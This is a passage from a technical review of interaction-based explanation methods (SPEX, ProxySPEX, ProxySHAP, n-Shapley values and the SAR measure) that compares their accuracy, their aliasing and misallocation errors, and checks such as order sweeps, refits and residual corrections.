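SPEX did better than the first-order fit in every group, by anywhere from 0.04 to 0.49. On the longest reviews, it still left 29% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error was over half of the output's standard deviation, even on random masks.

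Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX later in 2025. They used DistilBERT for reviews, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the questions, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for captioned photographs. They compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, a first-order fit with an ℓ1 penalty. Averaged over the four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than the LASSO's, depending on the number of masks. As they added masks, the LASSO's R² levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising. All the models in both papers are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

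Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because Kang and colleagues had shown that its R² can be negative. That is a fair reason not to use Shapley values to predict outputs on random masks, but it doesn't mean the values are wrong. In the ten-feature example, they are exact and have an R² of −9.2. Kang and colleagues make the same point when they describe Shapley values as efficient rather than faithful. For the longest reviews, the SHAP figures probably also contain aliasing, since KernelSHAP estimated over a thousand scores from about 43,000 masks.

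The trade-off is clearer on the shorter HotpotQA inputs, which have 8 to 15 sentences. Faith-Banzhaf's average R² rose from 0.63 at order two to 0.84 at order four, while Faith-Shap's was −19.14 at order two, −2.33 at order three and 0.73 at order four. Sampling error is probably not the main reason for the difference, because Kang and colleagues used more model runs than there are masks for most of these inputs. Since the two indices differ only in how they weight the masks, these models, too, seem to behave differently near the unmasked input than on a typical random mask.

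### Removal tests

Both papers also start from the unmasked input, remove the $r$ features whose removal should change the output most according to the surrogate, and measure how much the model's output actually changes. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX produced a larger change than any competing method. On film reviews of that length, it was about level with second-order indices. On longer inputs, it beat all first-order methods. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the LASSO. With the same number of masks, SPEX beat the LASSO only on film reviews.

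These results are good evidence that including interactions helps find influential features in the original input, but they don't show that the scores are the right size. The test uses the surrogate only to choose which features to remove and never compares the predicted change with the actual one. In the ten-feature example, removing any feature lowers the output by 55%, so every explanation in the table would get the same test result, including the one that predicts a fall of 1.2 instead of 11.

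Thies and colleagues report R² alongside a related test for CLIP. The test adds features to an empty input in order of importance, removes them from the full input in the same order, and measures the area between the two output curves. On 200 captioned photographs, their own method, ProxySHAP, scored better than ProxySPEX on both measures. At least on this task, R² can be a reasonable guide to which of two methods ranks features better, even if it does not limit the error on the unmasked input.

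In a third test, Kang and colleagues used HotpotQA, where human annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. The ten strongest interactions from SPEX matched these sentences better than the ten strongest from third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. But the annotations show what a person needs to answer the question, and a model may have relied on something else.

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) rate explanation methods on five levels of evidence. Yu also co-wrote *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX*, yet they rate SPEX's evidence as partial on three levels and missing on the other two, which concern stable, unambiguous meaning and confirmation by new experiments. They note that the evidence comes from only a handful of datasets, and that annotators marked pieces of text rather than interactions between them. They also argue that average accuracy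 is not enough to judge an AI system's predictions, and ask for measures such as worst-case error. The case for such measures is at least as strong for a surrogate that stands in for the system.

### The trolley puzzle

The best-known example from *SPEX* is the altered trolley problem from the first section. The trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain the person who pulls it, who hasn't stretched. The question is whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini nearly always gave the wrong answer, "False".

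Kang and colleagues defined the value function as the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" after replacing words with a placeholder. SHAP values indicated that the word "trolley" hurt the model and that the sentence about stretching helped it. The four-word interaction that SPEX found was negative, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

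The two accounts are consistent. SPEX estimates Fourier coefficients. If the interaction is one of these, the exact Shapley values include none of it because they depend only on odd-order terms, so SHAP could not have found it with any number of model runs.

Nobody knows how GPT-4o mini arrives at "False", so neither account can be checked against a known answer. The synonym tests from the first section, published in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), suggest that "trolley" alone is not the cause. They do not establish a four-way interaction, because replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have had the same effect, as might replacing four other words.

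It is also unclear how well the interaction describes the intact puzzle. Kang and colleagues masked a part of the prompt that has about 47 words, and a random mask removes about half of them. The word "away", which makes the right answer obvious, is missing from half of the masked prompts. The fourth-order coefficient is thus an average over many damaged prompts, a large share of which no longer state the altered puzzle.

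Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which was right 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever", while SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching and found a third-order interaction in "you haven't yet". When they deleted that sentence, accuracy rose, but only to 20.8%. This test on a nearly complete prompt supports the idea that the sentence as a whole hurts the model's accuracy, but it does not test the third-order interaction separately.

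### The case for measuring the whole function

One defense of R² is that it is meant to measure accuracy across masks rather than at one point. Kang and colleagues make this argument when they discuss the removal tests, writing that Shapley-based methods aim to find a small set of influential features, whereas SPEX learns the function over all possible masks. Matching the model on the unmasked input is trivial, since any set of scores with the right total will do it, but R² at least tests predictions that the surrogate could get wrong.

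For some purposes, the whole function matters too. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to remove from a Llama model. They kept only a fraction of the heads in selected layers, so the masks that mattered had many heads missing. The pruned models answered history questions more accurately than those pruned with the LASSO. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to training data, where a mask selects training examples and the output is the prediction of a model trained on them. The full training set is only one of many masks, and someone may well want to know what a model trained on half the data would predict.

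The reply is weaker when someone asks why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. The full prompt then matters most, followed by versions with a few words changed. Zhang and colleagues, whose definition the two SPEX papers use, consider it unnecessary in practice to interpret a model over every mask, and they usually measure the error near the original input. None of the three tests in *SPEX* compares the surrogate's prediction for the unmasked input with the model's actual output, although that comparison takes at most one more model run.

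## Which checks and corrections reduce these errors, and at what cost?

Comparing the surrogate with the model on the unmasked input takes the least computation of any check. The other checks and corrections take more, and most address either misallocation or aliasing but not both.

### Error by number of features removed

For Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor, comparing the explanation with the model on the unmasked input is uninformative, because both methods satisfy efficiency and so match the model there by construction. Masks that remove one or two features are more useful. With $n$ features, $n$ further model runs cover every mask that removes one feature, and a few dozen random masks for each larger number removed show how the error grows with distance from the original input. Errors should be reported separately for each number of features removed, not averaged together.

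A large error shows that the surrogate is missing something, but it doesn't identify the missing group or separate the effect of the index from that of the sampled masks.

If the error is concentrated near the unmasked input, one can refit with a higher $p$, the probability that a mask keeps each feature. Another reason to raise $p$ is that heavily masked images become unrecognisable and heavily masked captions become ambiguous (*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*).

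However, a higher $p$ can make the scores harder to read. For a pure interaction of three features, the order-two fit gives each pair a score of $p$, each single feature $-p^2$ and the constant $p^3$:

| $p$ | Each pair | Each single feature | Constant | Prediction for the unmasked input (true: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

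At $p = 0.9$ the surrogate is almost exact on the unmasked input, but the misallocated shares are larger than before. Aliasing can also get worse, because estimating a pair's interaction requires masks that remove both features. These make up a quarter of all masks at $p = 0.5$ but only 1% at $p = 0.9$, or about 20 per pair in a sample of 2,000.

### Raising the maximum order

Misallocation depends on where the explanation stops, so a natural test is to let it go further and see which scores move. The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg form a sequence made for this, from the Shapley values at order one to the Möbius coefficients at the full number of features. Writing $I$ for the older Shapley interaction index, the step from order $k-1$ to order $k$ gives each group of size $k$ the score $I(S)$ and updates the smaller groups by

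$$e_k(S) = e_{k-1}(S) + B_{k-|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| = k}} I(T).$$

The $B_j$ are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin $B_1 = -1/2$, $B_2 = 1/6$ and $B_3 = 0$. If the model has no interactions of order $k$ or above, every $I(T)$ in the sum is zero and the explanation does not change. If the scores are exact, any change therefore proves that the shorter explanation left out interactions of order $k$ or above.

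For a pure interaction of four features, the sequence is:

| Order | Each single feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | no score | no score | no score |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | no score | no score |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | no score |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bordt and von Luxburg ran such a sweep on a random forest that predicts income, and found that it relied on interactions of very high order. They also plotted each person's score for age against their age, for a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same task. At order one, the points scatter around a trend because the score includes interactions between age and the person's other features. At order ten, which covers all the features, the score depends only on age.

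A sweep can also miss interactions. For the three-feature majority function, each single feature scores 1/3 at orders one and two, and every pair scores 0 at order two, so the function looks purely additive. At order three, the scores become 0 for single features, 1 for pairs and −2 for the triple. Going up by at least two orders before concluding that the scores have settled is safer. This precaution is essential for Shapley values when the masks come in complementary pairs, because *PolySHAP* proves that fits of orders one and two then return the same estimates for any model.

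Estimated scores can also move because the larger fit leaves fewer spare masks. The size of the fit limits the highest order a sweep can reach. With 100 features, a fit up to order two has 5,050 scores, one up to order three has 166,750, and one up to order four has about 4.1 million.

### Refitting on fresh masks

One can estimate how much of a score is aliasing by drawing a second sample of masks by the same rule and fitting the explanation again. For a least-squares fit, the misallocated share is the same both times, so if the model is deterministic, any difference between the two fits comes from the choice of masks. When each fit has a standard error of $s$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about $1.4s$. The extra runs also improve the explanation, because pooling the two samples lowers the standard error to about $0.7s$.

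If the masks are designed, the second set must differ from the first. In the earlier four-feature example, the first set could be the even masks and the second set the odd masks.

Two fits can agree on a wrong score because both repeat the errors built into the method. Faith-Shap gives each pair in a pure three-way interaction about 1/2 in every fit. An ℓ1 penalty shrinks the coefficients in both fits, and a version of ProxySPEX with trees of depth three will miss a four-way term on any sample. The order sweep and the refit are therefore most useful together. A score that barely changes with fresh masks but does change when the order rises probably contains a misallocated share.

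### The variance left above each order

Both of these checks look at individual scores. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, propose a single number for everything an explanation of order $r$ has to omit. Their SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\min_{g \text{ of order } r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(v(S)-g(S))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(v)},$$

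which is 1 minus the R² of the best possible surrogate of that order. If the masks keep each feature independently with probability $p$, they prove that

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(v)}\sum_{|B|>r} \big[p(1-p)\big]^{|B|}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_B v\big)^2,$$

where the expectation averages the discrete derivative of $B$ over backgrounds. At $p = 1/2$, each term in the sum is the squared Fourier coefficient of an omitted group. SAR is then exactly the share of the variance that belongs to interactions above order $r$. For a pure interaction of three features, SAR is 4/7 at order one and 1/7 at order two. This reading fails under the Shapley weights used by KernelSHAP, because those weights make the presence of one feature correlate with the presence of another.

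SAR also limits how often the best surrogate puts two random masks in the wrong order. If each pair of masks is weighted by the squared difference between their true outputs, the weighted share of misordered pairs is at most $\mathrm{SAR}_r$. This holds because the surrogate can reverse a pair only if its errors on the two masks differ by at least as much as the true outputs do.

The scores alone are not enough to calculate SAR. Under independent sampling, the omitted terms can change without affecting the best coefficients up to order $r$, so measuring them requires model runs that were not used in the fit.

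Ma and colleagues applied the measure inside language models. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed random subsets of them (masks), leaving the rest of the activity untouched. One output they measured was the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They used 384 masks per prompt, 256 for fitting and 128 for measuring the error.

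The measured error combines the omitted variance with the aliasing in the fitted coefficients. For random masks, fitting $q$ coefficients to $m$ masks should inflate the error by a factor of roughly $m/(m-q)$. A second-order fit to 16 features has 137 coefficients, so the inflation is considerable here. Ma and colleagues varied the number of masks in the fit, which makes it possible to test this rule. The last column divides their measured error by the factor:

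| Masks in the fit | Measured variance left above order two | After dividing by $m/(m-137)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.07% | 0.44% |
| 192 | 1.52% | 0.43% |
| 224 | 1.10% | 0.43% |
| 256 | 0.92% | 0.43% |

The corrected figure hardly changes, which suggests that interactions above order two account for only about 0.43% of the variance. Even with 256 masks, more than half of the measured error is aliasing. With 160 masks, aliasing is so strong that the pairwise model ranked unseen masks better than the first-order model did in only 9 of 18 settings, compared with all 18 when 224 or more masks were used.

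Those settings combine three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with six tasks. The median first-order SAR was between 1.5% and 8.2%, so adding up single-feature effects works well on average. Including pairs raised the rank correlation with the true outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether this simplicity comes from the learned features or from the model around them. They mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same sum and the same span, then repeated the measurement. The learned features had a lower first-order SAR than the mixed ones in all 18 settings. In Mistral-7B, the medians were 2.2% for the learned features and 12.0% for the mixed ones on verb agreement, but 6.5% and 6.6% on a number-comparison task.

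First-order descriptions did much worse for steering, where researchers add feature directions to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions and measured Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The first-order fit left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise fit left 39%. Adding pairwise terms raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78, but the pairwise fit still ranked many combinations in the wrong order. Someone who tunes each direction separately could easily end up with a poor combination.

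The size of SAR is less certain than the rankings. When Ma and colleagues drew five fresh sets of masks for the same prompts, the estimates typically varied by 14% at order one and 18% at order two, while the rank correlations varied by less than 0.4%. Like R², SAR averages over masks, so a high value can indicate that an explanation omits a lot, but a low value does not show that it is accurate for the unmasked input. In the ten-feature example, SAR is only 0.03 at order two.

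### Correcting the surrogate's residual

Methods like ProxySPEX fit trees to the model's outputs and then report the interactions of the trees. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, adds an estimate of what the trees missed. It relies on linearity. For the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices,

$$I_v(S) = I_g(S) + I_{v-g}(S),$$

so the score of the model is the score of the surrogate $g$ plus the score of the *residual* $v - g$.

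ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly. A mask reaches a given leaf of a tree only if it keeps certain features and removes certain others. For example, a leaf with value $c$ that is reached only when the mask keeps feature 1 and removes feature 2 contributes $c\,x_1(1-x_2)$, whose Möbius coefficients are $c$ for feature 1 and $-c$ for the pair. Thies and colleagues derive a formula for any leaf's contribution and sum over the leaves. The time per interaction grows with the number of nodes in the trees, whereas the time for the Fourier method in ProxySPEX can grow as $4^d$ with the depth $d$.

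The second part is an average over the sampled masks:

$$\hat I_{v-g}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m w_S(M_j)\,\big(v(M_j)-g(M_j)\big).$$

The weight $w_S(M_j)$ is the signed weight of mask $M_j$ in the index divided by the probability of drawing it. Each mask contributes to the estimate for every group, so the correction needs no further model runs.

Some of these weights are very large. Suppose the sampling first picks a mask size at random and then a random mask of that size. With 30 features, the mask that keeps only features 1 and 2 turns up about once in 13,500 draws, but when it does, its residual enters the score of that pair with a weight of 465. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the correction for Shapley interactions is at most of order

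$$\frac{R^2 \log n}{m} \ \text{ for single features}, \qquad \frac{R^2\, n^{s-1}}{m} \ \text{ for groups of } s \ge 2 \text{ features},$$

where $R$ is the largest residual on any mask. Some value functions reach these rates, so no better general bound exists for this estimator. Filling in the constants from the proof, with 10,000 masks, gives the following limits on the standard error as a share of $R$:

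| Features | Single feature | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| 100 | 3% | 15% | 76% |

The correction helps only if the bias it removes is larger than the noise it adds, which is usually true for single features. With 100 features, a triple's true residual score would stand out from noise at this limit only if it were close to the largest residual on any mask.

The theorem assumes that the masks used for the correction are independent of the surrogate. ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the surrogate and to correct it, so the bound doesn't strictly apply. Because the trees were fit to those masks, their residuals there are probably smaller than elsewhere, which would make the correction too small. Thies and colleagues nevertheless found that splitting the masks between the two steps gave worse results, presumably because each step then had fewer masks.

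Their tests on 32 datasets from TabArena, a benchmark of tabular prediction tasks, agree with the theory. The correction reliably improved single-feature scores. For pairs, it helped on datasets with up to about 90 features if there were enough masks. For triples, it made the estimates worse above about 30 features, even with large samples. For Banzhaf pairs, it stopped helping at around 35 features with 35,000 masks, even though the variance bound for Banzhaf interactions grows only with the square root of $n$.

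Thies and colleagues therefore advise correcting mainly when there are fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs with $n$ features, an explanation of order $k$ should use far more than $n^{k-1}$ masks. With 1,000 features, that means far more than 1,000 masks for pairs and far more than a million for triples.

Across 54 datasets, including images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ had lower errors for pairwise interactions on some datasets with around 30 features and many masks. Much of this evidence comes from boosted-tree models, which favours tree-based surrogates. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP's advantage persists for transformers and other non-tree models. For CLIP, with about 60 to 72 features per input, the correction made the computation about ten times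 slower and did not improve the explanation.

A surrogate without a correction can still be accurate if its structure fits the model. *TN-SHAP-G* explains a prediction about a molecule using a network of small arrays connected the same way as the molecule's atoms. On small molecules, its Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones after as few as 50 model runs. The method assumes that distant atoms interact mainly through the atoms between them, and any effect that violates this assumption is missing from the scores or distorts them.

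Correcting the residual removes errors in estimating an index but does not change its definition. Even with a perfect correction, the older Shapley interaction index would still give 1/2 to each pair in a pure three-way interaction. The tree formulas that Thies and colleagues derive for Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor also include the shares of interactions above the maximum order. ProxySHAP can therefore estimate an index more accurately while the scores still include misallocated higher-order interactions.

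### Models with a bounded order

Someone who is free to choose the model can avoid the problem at its source. A *neural additive model* of order $k$ has a separate small network for each of several groups of at most $k$ features, and adds up their outputs:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{|T| \le k} f_T(x_T).$$

Masking a feature outside $T$ doesn't affect $f_T$, so the value function has no Möbius coefficients above order $k$. An explanation of order $k$ therefore has no higher-order interactions to misallocate. A fit that includes every term up to that order is exact if the masks determine the coefficients uniquely, so there is no aliasing either. With 12 features, this takes 79 suitably chosen masks at order two and 794 at order four.

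The guarantee requires the explanation to use the sum, because converting the sum into a probability is nonlinear and adds higher-order interactions. It also depends on how the explanation removes features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the explanation recovers the terms of an additive model when replacement values are drawn independently of the remaining features. Guessing the missing features from the remaining ones can create interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model outputs feature 1, and feature 2 is always a copy of it. Either feature alone then reveals the full output, as do both together, so the explanation gives the pair a negative interaction even though the model never uses feature 2.

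How much accuracy a bounded model gives up depends on the task. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, compared additive models of different orders. Going from order one to order two raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on California Housing and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, but made no difference on a heart disease dataset. On Bike Sharing, which has 12 features, they went up to order four with models in which only small clusters of features could interact:

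| Order | Accuracy | Inputs with a usable explanation | Mean time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6% | essentially all | 243 seconds |
| 3 | 91.8% | essentially all | 914 seconds |
| 4 | 93.0% | 31.8% | 3,501 seconds |

At order four, only 1,096 of 3,450 inputs had a usable explanation within the one-hour limit. The mean time for that order covers only those inputs, which were probably the easier ones.

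Refaeli and colleagues explain a prediction with the smallest set of features that guarantees it, however the other features vary within a small range, rather than with interaction scores. For a first-order model, the number of checks needed to find this set grows in proportion to the model's size. They prove that allowing interactions, even only up to a fixed order, makes the problem as hard as it is for unrestricted networks, where the number of checks can grow exponentially. Their algorithm avoids this growth when the interacting features form small, separate clusters, but the clusters on Bike Sharing grew from at most four features at order two to at most six at order four.

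The fall to 31.8% therefore results from having to prove that a prediction cannot change. Calculating every interaction score for the order-four model would still take at most 794 model runs. Limiting the interaction order of an existing large language model is much harder. One could train an additive model to imitate it, but that model would be another surrogate and would need the same checks near the unmasked input.
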